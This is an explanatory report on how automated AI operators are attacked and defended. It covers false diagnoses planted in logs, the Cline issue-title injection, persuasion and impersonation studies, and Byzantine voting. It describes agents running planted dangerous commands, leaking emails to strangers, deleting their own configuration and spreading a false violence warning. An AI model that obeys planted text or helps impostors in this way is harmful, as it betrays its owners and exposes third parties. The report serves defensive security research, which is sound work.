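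Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer. The evidence for this is weaker than the overall rates suggest, because seven of the ten additional successes against GPT-4o, compared with GPT-4.1, came from HotelReservation. On the other two applications, the attack succeeded in 58 of 60 trials against GPT-4o and 55 of 60 against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was clearly better at dismissing garbled text, but only slightly better with readable text. Even in the hardest combination for the attacker, Flash with GPT-4.1 on HotelReservation, nine of 15 attacks succeeded, and a real attacker could try again after a failure.

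The attack also worked when the operator was started in other ways. In tests with Flash and GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 11 of 15 trials when the operator ran on a schedule without an alert, and in all ten trials when failed logins triggered the alert.

The applications in these experiments had no real fault, which gave the attacker an important advantage because the false diagnosis had no true one to compete with. An agent investigating a broken system might find the real cause first. The experiments also counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the harmful remedy, whether or not anyone then exploited it. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from August 2024 and April 2025, so 90% is not a reliable estimate for an operator built on a model from late 2026.

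### Why a false diagnosis works where a command fails

Standard prompt injections all failed in the same system. Pasquini and colleagues used the easiest setting for the attacker, SocialNet with ReAct and GPT-4o, where the false diagnosis had succeeded in all 15 trials. They replaced the false diagnosis with ten well-known kinds of injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions and harmful requests presented as fiction. They tried each kind three times, with GPT-4o's external safeguards switched off.

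The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of these trials and sometimes recommended countermeasures, such as limiting requests from suspicious addresses. It ignored the text in 42.9% and ran out of actions in 3.6%. (These percentages fit 28 trials, although ten injections tried three times should make 30.)

Developers train models to resist commands to abandon their task. A false diagnosis instead appears to help with the task, because the agent is looking for a cause and a remedy and the text supplies both. To reject it, the model has to detect that the explanation is false or that it came from a stranger. Pasquini and colleagues call the method "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what its designers wanted, but here the attacker plants the shortcut.

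The comparison is slightly uneven because the attacker tailored the false diagnoses to the incident, while the standard injections were unrelated to it. The attack software also labelled the false diagnoses as solutions or as hints from a person. The experiment shows that tailored false diagnoses work better than generic commands, but a command tailored to the incident might also have worked.

Filters that look for prompt injections were little help. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every false diagnosis, and the research system DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged harmless text. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the filters missed the attack because it did not try to change the task, and because PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from a log.

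### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents often made the attacker's story more convincing. In one trial, the attacker planted a false claim that the web server had caused the errors. The agent looked up the server's exact name and version, which the planted text had not included, and added them to its report. A reviewer who checked the version and found it correct might then trust the rest of the report.

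Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details make a false diagnosis more likely to get past human and automated reviewers. They did not test this on people, so it remains a plausible guess. They also say the details are not publicly available, but in their failed-login test the attacker's own text contained the same version number, so at least that detail was probably visible from outside.

A reviewer may be misled if they see only the agent's report, which looks professional. The log entry behind it shows repair advice where a username should be, which would make many engineers suspicious. Recording each stage of a diagnosis separately could help a reviewer trace an idea to its origin. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with four recorded stages, which made it possible to find the stage that had gone wrong and rerun the diagnosis from there.

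### Replacing outsiders' words with labels

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on programs writing most log entries from fixed templates, in which outsiders control only certain fields. The researchers argue that those fields seldom help much in diagnosing a fault.

The owner prepares the defence before the operator goes into service:

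1. A program explores the application and lists the places where it accepts input. The owner can add any that the program missed.
2. The program sends failing requests with a unique test string in each field.
3. It searches all the telemetry for the test string. Any field that contains the string is one that outsiders can control.
4. It derives a template for each affected type of entry, separating the fixed parts from the variable ones. Ordinary software can do this for strictly structured data. For looser log lines, a language model writes a matching pattern from five examples containing different random characters, and software tests the pattern and asks for corrections if it fails.

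Once the operator is running, AIOpsShield intercepts each piece of telemetry and compares it with the templates. It replaces the contents of every field that outsiders control with a neutral label, such as "User#12", and always uses the same label for the same value. In the ticket shop, the operator could still see that 400 requests had failed on the same missing page and when they failed, but not what the visitors had typed. People can still read the original logs.

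AIOpsShield created 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. To see whether the labels made the agent less useful, they tested Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 ordinary faults, three times each. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

That test of usefulness was small, and the agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time under both conditions, so those five could not show any harm. All 12 tasks came from two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and neither seems to depend on what customers type. If, for example, the ticket shop crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the labels would hide the most important clue.

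### Gaps in the defence

AIOpsShield protects only the fields it has found. It searches for them with the same software that the attack uses to explore and send requests, so its templates cover the places the attack reached. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence that AIOpsShield would stop an attacker who finds a field the software missed, perhaps in a feature that only paying customers can see.

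Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely if the owner prepares carefully, because the owner can read the application's source code and most attackers cannot. This access helps, but an attacker needs only one field that the owner missed. New versions of the application may also log new data, so the owner would have to repeat the search after updates. The researchers acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure that a template can capture. They also acknowledge that automatically written patterns may be wrong, and recommend checking them by hand.

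The tests did not include an attacker who knew about AIOpsShield and tried to evade it, and no such attempt appears to have been published. The defence also does not cover other sources an operator might rely on, such as a corrupted knowledge store, a malicious tool or a false ticket.

Even if the owner removes text written by outsiders from logs and alerts, an attacker can still send thousands of failing requests, and the operator will still see a surge of errors. It might respond by restarting a healthy service or blocking a range of addresses that includes real customers. To prevent that, the owner would need the same kinds of protection against false demand that a scheduler needs.

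### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments of Pasquini and colleagues on models from 2026. The closest test, *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026), planted commands in logs, error reports and other records on Amazon's cloud and asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. Each model faced 32 malicious records five times, and the test software intercepted any commands before they could do damage.

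Shah also gave the models ten harmless records for comparison. The table shows how often each model ran the exact planted command and how often it ran any command that the test software classed as dangerous.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
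| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written and identified an injection in 72% of trials. But it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, compared with none on harmless records, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on malicious ones, so its dangerous commands are not evidence that the planted text influenced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest.

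Planted text worked better when it made a command look like part of an official repair procedure than when it openly claimed to override the model's instructions. Against GPT-4o, one of the disguised attacks succeeded in all five trials, while one of the obvious ones failed in all five. This supports Pasquini and colleagues' explanation.

Shah's results are not a direct replication. Shah placed the text directly in the records without testing whether an outsider could get it there through failed requests, and an ordinary visitor may be unable to influence some of the records, such as software build output. Shah also wrote all the attacks by hand and classified commands with unvalidated patterns. The results still suggest that a rate measured on GPT-4o can be far too high for some newer models.

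Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate at which they ran planted commands to 30% for Llama and less than 2% for the others. But a model could obey that instruction and still recommend the attacker's remedy in its report. This rate excludes such recommendations, which Pasquini and colleagues would have counted as successful attacks.

Among the cloud companies' own filters, Google's missed all 32 malicious records, Microsoft's caught one, and Amazon's did not inspect the results that tools return to a model. According to Shah, the filters detected the same text when it was outside a log entry.

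More evidence may come slowly, because researchers usually test automated operators on accidental faults. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which presents a diagnostic system for Kubernetes, discusses several benchmarks that use running systems. As far as its authors know, none includes an adversary who tampers with the knowledge that the agent consults.

### When the attacker's words are the evidence

Replacing outsiders' text with labels is harder to justify in a security investigation. Someone attacking a website may put database commands into a web address, and replacing the address with a label would hide the attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems that investigate security incidents, but their defence would remove much of what those systems need to read.

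In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a security assistant. They had it read artificial log entries that recorded attacks, with added text meant to hide each attack. False claims of authority often worked, but direct commands to classify an entry as harmless never did.

Forged structure, which made the log seem to have ended with a harmless verdict, succeeded in 17% of classifications and 96% of summaries. In the summaries, the assistant rarely said explicitly that the entry was harmless. It usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, so a monitor that looked only for false verdicts would have missed almost all of these failures.

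Pandey and Bhujang then tried to separate the log's contents from the assistant's instructions. They put tags around each field and added a warning that the contents were untrusted data, but forged structure still succeeded in 75% of summaries. Adding a filter for suspicious keywords reduced this to 27%. In another version with the tags and warning, limiting the assistant to prepared answers gave a rate of 38%. This limit keeps planted text out of the output, but the text can still influence which answer the model chooses.

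These figures come from one small, old model that could not take any action. The study also shows how quickly such results go out of date. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published findings predicted that direct commands would succeed in 92% of unprotected classifications, but the actual figure was zero.

Cloud investigations have the same problem even when the intruder has valid credentials and causes no errors. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that sets up decoy storage no legitimate user has reason to touch, and has an AI agent investigate anyone who does. Cloud providers record the names of requested files exactly as the client supplied them. If the decoy accepts uploads, an intruder who suspects a trap can choose file names to mislead the agent that reads them.

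Their proposed solution treats log fields differently depending on who supplied them. The software groups events into sessions using only information from the cloud provider, such as the credential and the source address, so planted text cannot change the grouping. Fields that the client supplied still reach the model, but the software first shortens them, neutralises special characters and marks them as data. This preserves the evidence, though the results from Pandey and Bhujang suggest that marking text as data gives limited protection.

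Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge that their prototype implements only the grouping, and they say nobody should put such a system into production without the other protections. Their ten test scenarios involved actions such as listing, reading and deleting files, so the tests do not measure how well the separation would resist planted text.

Removing untrusted text impairs agents more in some jobs than in others. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted text that imitates the boundaries between pieces of data on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Stripping out characters that could serve as boundaries made attacks less successful but made the models much less useful, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. AIOpsShield avoided most of this loss because its agent could diagnose the tested faults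 without reading what customers had written.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents on Kubernetes, assumes that a planted log line can give an attacker full control over which tools the agent uses and how. So it concentrates on restricting what the agent can do.

An owner could also divide the work between two agents. One would make repairs but see only labels, while the other would read the full text but be unable to change anything. The second agent would still have to report its findings to the first, and if it did so in ordinary prose, it could pass on the attacker's false diagnosis. Limiting it to a short list of permitted findings would be safer, although planted text could still influence which finding it chose.

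## Impersonation and persuasion of automated operators

An attacker can plant text in a log that an automated operator reads as evidence, or write to the operator directly with a request. Social engineering means getting someone to act through a false identity, a pretext or an appeal, and it has long worked on help desk staff.

Suppose the ticket shop's operator takes requests by chat, and one of its settings limits how many pages each visitor can load per minute. An attacker who wants to remove the limit could write that the head of operations needs it lifted before sales open in ten minutes. The message could add that an open ticket describes the problem, that the security team approved the change yesterday and that the monitoring agent recommends it too. All of these claims, including the appeals to authority and urgency, carry over from human offices because they are only words, and the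 operator may have nothing else to judge the request by.

### The confused deputy

The attacker in this example isn't allowed to change the limit, but the operator is, so the shop's access controls work correctly throughout. Security engineers call a component like the operator a "confused deputy" because someone else gets it to use its legitimate rights on their behalf. Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too, but with a language model the attacker can make the request in plain English.

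A group of agents contains more deputies that an attacker can manipulate. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attacker who manipulates one agent into carrying out privileged operations for another. A generative AI model produced the first version of the paper's catalogue of 193 threats, and an expert then reviewed it, so the catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what happens in practice.

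Model developers train their systems to refuse harmful requests, such as those for drug-making instructions, no matter who asks. That training is less help to an automated operator, which has to judge who is making a request as well as the request itself. For example, lifting a limit is routine maintenance if the head of operations asks for it, but an attack if an outsider does.

### Persuasion experiments on chat models

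The largest experiments on persuading language models did not involve infrastructure. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classic persuasion techniques could get GPT-4o-mini to do things it is supposed to refuse, such as insulting the user. The model complied in 72% of conversations with a persuasion technique and 33% of those without one. Meincke and colleagues now describe this as a preliminary study.

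Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. In every conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances, using matched prompts with and without each of seven persuasion techniques. They ran every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

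| Technique | Example | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user says they copied out some notes by hand for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | The service appears to be about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
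| Social proof | Other students commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Several of these techniques resemble pressures an attacker could put on an automated operator. The scarcity example used a countdown, which is a form of urgency, and a message from a fellow agent may work like an appeal to unity. An attacker could imitate the commitment technique by first asking for harmless maintenance.

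The percentages are harder to apply to automated operators. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so the results show how much persuasion can sway a model that might do either. They also warn against ranking the techniques, because the effects varied a lot with the wording. In the commitment example, the plain prompt had no earlier exchange, so some of the increase may be due to the model having a similar answer in its context. An operator that has no objection to a request may also comply without persuasion.

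Meincke and colleagues think models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and favour their own group, and from training that rewards agreeable answers. The models sometimes detected the attempt at persuasion, and one model's reasoning included the comment that the user was "trying to butter me up".

### Agents with email and a command shell

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about operators. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents built with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messages, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual server, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a shell for running commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were looking for single failures, so their cases show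 what can happen but not how often.

Strangers often got what they wanted without impersonating anyone. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher accused an agent called Ash of breaching his privacy, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of emails in a precise format. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly of emails that had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a researcher a social security number, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email containing it.

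Impersonation worked when the attacker changed channels. One researcher took the display name of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where Ash had already turned the researcher down, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was not Chris's and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. The researcher then got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

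Other attempts failed. An agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake tags claiming administrator rights, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails. The agents seem to have been more wary of requests that looked like hacking than of requests that looked like office work. For the same reason, false diagnoses planted in logs are less likely to put an agent on guard than open commands. But a refusal is weak evidence of safety, because several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new channel.

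These agents were personal assistants and did not run a grid or a cloud service. But an infrastructure operator can also shut down a system and delete its configuration, so these cases are closer to the problem than the chat experiments. The cases do not show whether one model is safer than the other, because different people attacked different agents in different ways.

### The Cline release

Cline is an AI coding assistant with about five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up a Claude-based agent to respond to new issues (problem reports) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

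In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that the title of an issue was enough to steer the agent. He worded the title as an error message saying that the agent had to install a helper program, which he had written, before it could continue. When he tried this on a copy of Cline's code repository, the agent installed the program every time.

The agent could only read code and write to issues in the repository, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the automated process that built and published a new version of Cline every night. An attacker controlling the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly process would then run them while it held the credentials for publishing Cline. This would have made the nightly process a second confused deputy, even though it used no language model.

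Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline and published his findings on 9 February. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish a version of that program that also installed OpenClaw.

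The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The attacker had added nothing malicious, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considered the overall impact low. Someone with the same credential could have published malware.

The attacker probably got the credential by deceiving the agent. Khan found that failures in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February matched the traces of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. He calls the agent the "most obvious path" but does not claim to have proved it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen the credential but does not say how this one did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security newsletter, states as fact that the attacker used Khan's method on the agent,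 but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.

Nobody disputes that the agent was vulnerable to this attack for seven weeks. Rizwan concludes that giving a language model a shell while it reads outsiders' text amounts to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline says any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

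### How automated operators differ from people

An attacker can test a message on a copy of an automated operator before using it, as Khan did with his title on a copy of Cline's setup. Anyone can rent the model a company uses. A message that works on one operator may also work on others that run the same model with similar instructions, whereas a con artist who phones several help desks has to deal with a different person each time.

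However, two copies of a model don't always give the same answer. When a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Their memories and earlier conversations differed, and chance may also have contributed. This variation offers limited protection to an owner with many operators, since the attacker may need only one of them to agree.

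An engineer who doubts a request can usually phone the supposed sender or walk over to their desk, while an agent has only the channels its owner has connected. An agent may also be unable to end a conversation. One agent, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it had no way to block messages and kept replying. It was still promising to leave the chat server after a researcher had pressed it for over an hour, and stopped when its owner told it to stay.

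Software is better than people at simple, frequent checks. Nguyen and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many requests approve them without reading, and an attacker slips in a dangerous one at a busy time. A program can compare a sender's ID with a list as reliably on the thousandth request as on the first. The owner benefits only if ordinary code does the checking every time. Ash, for example, checked the ID in one channel but relied on the display name in the next.

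### How a false claim loses its source

Suppose the ticket shop uses an intake agent to summarise tickets and a repair agent to make changes. A customer falsely claims in a ticket that the security team has approved lifting the limit on page loads.

| Where the claim appears | Wording | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The security team approved lifting the limit yesterday | An unknown customer |
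| Intake agent's summary | Approved change still to do: lift the limit | The intake agent |
| Repair agent's change record | Limit lifted as approved | The repair agent |
| A search of the records next month | Limit lifted as approved | The shop's own history |

Only the customer lied. The intake agent summarised the text and left out who had made the claim, so the repair agent treated the approval as a colleague's finding. By the following month, an agent checking whether such changes are normal will find a precedent in the shop's own records, and deleting the ticket will not remove that precedent.

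Nguyen and colleagues describe the same weakness in general terms, in which one agent assumes that another's output is valid because it never sees the context. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, apply the idea to cars in which one agent interprets what the passenger wants and another plans the driving. A small distortion in the first can grow into unsafe behaviour in the second. Both groups reason from how such systems are designed, and neither measures how often these failures happen in running systems.

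Shapira and colleagues observed parts of this process. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays, each with its own rules of behaviour. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get another agent, Flux, to shut down by emailing it. Ash also sent Jarvis the link to the constitution, unprompted, and explained its purpose, so Jarvis received an outsider's rules on a fellow agent's recommendation.

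In another test, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a named man was planning violence and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed the warning to all its contacts. Within minutes, recipients were asking the researcher about it.

Agents can pass on well-founded suspicion in the same way. After the request to move a file, Doug warned Mira that the same researcher had made the same series of requests to both of them. The warning named the researcher and listed the requests, so Mira was able to check it against its own experience. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying.

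### Authenticated requesters

Ash did detect the impostor when it checked the account ID. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel. This depends on the platform having permanent IDs and on the model checking them every time. It would be safer for ordinary code to verify the sender, ideally with a cryptographic identity, before the model reads the message.

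A sender whose identity is known may still not be entitled to make a request. The researcher who got files from Doug and Mira was not impersonating anyone, and everyone who opened an issue with Cline had logged in to GitHub. The owner also needs a list of who may ask for what, and a program that enforces it.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) extends this to messages between agents. Each message carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and each agent gets a short-lived permission that covers only its current subtask. This would stop an outsider from forging a message from the ticket shop's intake agent. But if the intake agent wrote a mistaken summary, the message would still carry a valid code, and only the narrow permission would limit what the repair agent did with it.

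Ge also had a second language model judge whether each proposed action fitted the original task. In tests on artificial examples, five such judges blocked between 93.0% and 98.5% of actions that resulted from injected instructions or poisoned documents. Two models used in sequence blocked about 92% of attacks and 1.9% to 6.7% of harmless actions. If 100 of 10,000 actions were malicious, the two models would block about 92 attacks and raise 188 to 663 false alarms. Anyone reviewing the blocked actions would see two to seven false alarms for each real attack, which risks approval fatigue.

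In Ge's tests, the attackers knew nothing about the judge, and their instructions departed from the agent's task. With social engineering, the attacker's request may be the task. If the ticket is a request to lift the limit, a judge that checks for departures from the task would have no grounds to flag the operator for lifting it.

### Confirmation through a second channel

Checking a request through a second channel helps only if the attacker does not control that channel. One researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate, but they asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation and treated its answer as proof that nothing was wrong.

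They were right, because the email was false, but a thief who had stolen the account would have given the same answer. The two agents also congratulated each other on reaching the same conclusion, although both were relying on that one account. A vote among agents would have had the same flaw. When the researcher offered other proof of identity, Doug sensibly objected that the person making the claim had chosen the method. But this meant that an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have regained the agents' trust.

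The owner therefore has to choose the second channel in advance and keep it separate from the first. For example, the ticket shop's operator could send a prompt to a phone number from the staff directory and ignore any number given in the request. A recovery procedure, also agreed in advance, would deal with lost accounts.

Nguyen and colleagues point out two further weaknesses in approval systems. Some systems carry out a request if nobody answers in time, so an attacker who submits one on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit will succeed before anyone returns on Monday. These systems should treat silence as refusal. Approval screens may also describe a direct change to a live database only with a phrase such as "update customer record". The person confirming needs to see the exact change and who first asked for it.

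Even a good second channel takes time to use. If someone had to confirm every restart, the ticket shop would gain little from an automated operator, so the owner would probably reserve confirmation for changes that are dangerous or hard to undo. Splitting approval between several people adds protection but also more delay.

### Labels of origin

The false approval in the ticket would have done less damage if the repair agent had known that it came from a customer. Software could label each piece of text with who supplied it, and copy that label onto anything an agent writes after reading the text. The intake agent's summary would then be marked as based on an unverified customer's ticket, whatever the summary said. The owner could allow the repair agent to restart a copy of the program in response to a summary with that label, but not to remove a limit.

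Eslami and Yu propose something similar for cars. Their "trust boundaries" specify which inputs each agent may rely on and how it should treat messages from the others. A final rule-based check, which uses no language model, then rejects any manoeuvre that breaks physical or legal limits. This is a design on paper, and there appears to be no published test of whether labels of origin survive repeated hand-offs between language-model agents.

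A strict rule that every conclusion is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input would probably be unworkable. An operator that reads tickets and logs all day would soon have only untrusted conclusions, and would not be allowed to do anything important. Letting the model decide which inputs mattered would solve that problem, but the attacker's text could influence the decision.

The owner can avoid some of this by having the operator check claims where possible instead of trusting them. If a customer reports that a page is slow, the operator can measure the page. A program can also check a claim that the security team approved a change by looking for the approval before the repair agent acts, provided the organisation keeps all its approvals in one place. The program that carries out changes has to enforce such checks itself. Marking a message as untrusted before a model reads it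 may not be enough, since Pandey and Bhujang found that planted text still distorted most of a model's summaries after they had marked it this way.

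## Agreement among components

A single component's report may be false, so an owner may install several components that do the same job and act on what most of them report. This works well when few of them are wrong and their errors have different causes. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting enough of the components or something they all rely on.

### The median of five readings

Suppose five monitoring programs measure the load on the ticket shop's machines. Three report 50, 51 and 52%, while an attacker makes the other two report 90%. The average is 66.6%, just enough for an autoscaler with a 60% target to add copies. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 52%.

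If an owner has $2f+1$ readings and at most $f$ of them are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. The median and the $f$ readings above it make $f+1$ readings, so at least one of them is honest, and the median cannot exceed the highest honest reading. The same argument applied to the readings below the median shows that it cannot be lower than the lowest honest reading. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question also tolerates up to $f$ false votes out of $2f+1$, provided the honest voters agree.

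The guarantee fails if three of the five readings are false, because the attacker can then set the median to any number. For example, if the programs report 50, 51, 90, 90 and 90, and the three readings of 90 are false, the median is 90.

The median of the three honest readings is 51, but the attacker can move the result to 52 by adding two high readings or to 50 by adding two low ones. That difference hardly matters here, but if the honest readings were 40, 51 and 75, the same attacker could move the result to 40 or 75. The guarantee is therefore most useful when honest components nearly agree. The false readings don't have to look odd, since two readings of 53 would have moved the median to 52, as would two of 90.

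The components also have to measure the same thing. Most meters in a power grid measure different lines, so operators rely on consistency checks instead.

### Components that tell different lies

The median protects a group of controllers only if they all calculate it from the same readings. Suppose two honest controllers have readings of 50 and 52, and a compromised third reports 90 to the first and 10 to the second. The first then calculates a median of 52 and the second a median of 50. If the rule is to add capacity when the median is above 51, only the first will do so.

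A component that may behave arbitrarily, including sending different false information to different peers, is called Byzantine. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

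Three members cannot meet both requirements if one is a traitor and their messages are unsigned. Suppose a coordinator tells two routers whether to send traffic north or south, and the routers then compare the instructions they received.

| | Router 2 is compromised | The coordinator is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator tells router 1 | North | North |
| Coordinator tells router 2 | North | South |
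| Router 2 tells router 1 that it heard | South | South |

Router 1 receives the same two messages in both cases. It has to choose north in the first case, because the coordinator is honest, so it must also choose north in the second. By the same reasoning, router 2 has to choose south when the coordinator sends it "south". The two honest routers therefore send traffic in different directions in the second case.

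A group needs at least $3f+1$ members to cope with $f$ traitors. If $3f$ were enough, three computers could each simulate a third of the group and so solve the three-member problem, which has no solution. Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be suspicious of such informal arguments and pointed to a rigorous proof for the three-member case. They also showed that a group needs just as many members to agree even roughly, for example on a time of attack to within ten minutes.

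Four members can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The coordinator sends its order to three routers, each router relays what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three versions it then has. If one router is the traitor, the other two still each have two correct versions out of three. If the coordinator is the traitor, all three routers relay accurately and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice. This takes nine messages. Extending the method to two traitors among seven members takes 156, although later protocols need far fewer.

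Signatures make agreement easier because a member can no longer misreport what another said. If a compromised coordinator sends one router a signed order for "north" and the other a signed order for "south", the routers can exchange the orders, see the contradiction and fall back on an agreed default. Three members are then enough to cope with one traitor, and signed messages allow honest members to agree on an order however many traitors there are. But signatures do not help in a vote if most of the voters lie under their own valid keys.

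Lamport and colleagues also assumed that members can tell when a message is missing. On a real network, a delayed message looks the same as one that nobody sent. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed that with unpredictable delays, a group needs $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, even if members sign their messages. Since $f$ members may never reply, the others have to decide after hearing from $n-f$ of the $n$ members. Up to $f$ of those replies may be false, so the remaining $n-2f$ have to outnumber them, which requires $n > 3f$. Someone who intercepts messages can cause such delays, so a prudent owner would plan for this case.

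| How members share their readings | Members needed | For one bad member | For two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All see the same list | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Unsigned messages | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |
| Signed messages that arrive on time | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Signed messages with unpredictable delays | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |

### Agreeing on a falsehood

Consensus makes honest components agree, but if they all received the same false telemetry, they will agree on a falsehood. In the outage that Krentsel and colleagues reconstructed, five routing controllers with a perfect consensus protocol would have received the same incomplete map and agreed on bad routes.

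Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended several separate input devices for any important input, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. These devices may still share a supplier, a clock or a software update. A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly independent components fail, and even a fairly rare shared cause can remove most of the benefit of voting.

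Take three voters that are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose that half of each voter's errors come from one shared cause, such as a bad data feed. The feed fails 5% of the time and makes all three voters wrong. The rest of the time, each voter errs independently with probability $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

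$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(3 \times 0.053^2 \times 0.947 + 0.053^3\right) \approx 0.058$$

Voting now cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8% instead of 2.8%. Adding voters helps very little, because the shared cause keeps the error rate from falling below 5%.

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
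| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

These figures apply to accidents. An attacker who can reach the shared cause can trigger it at will, so the 5% does not measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

### Programs with different authors

One way to avoid shared causes is N-version programming, in which different people write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Reliability calculations for this method usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

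Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

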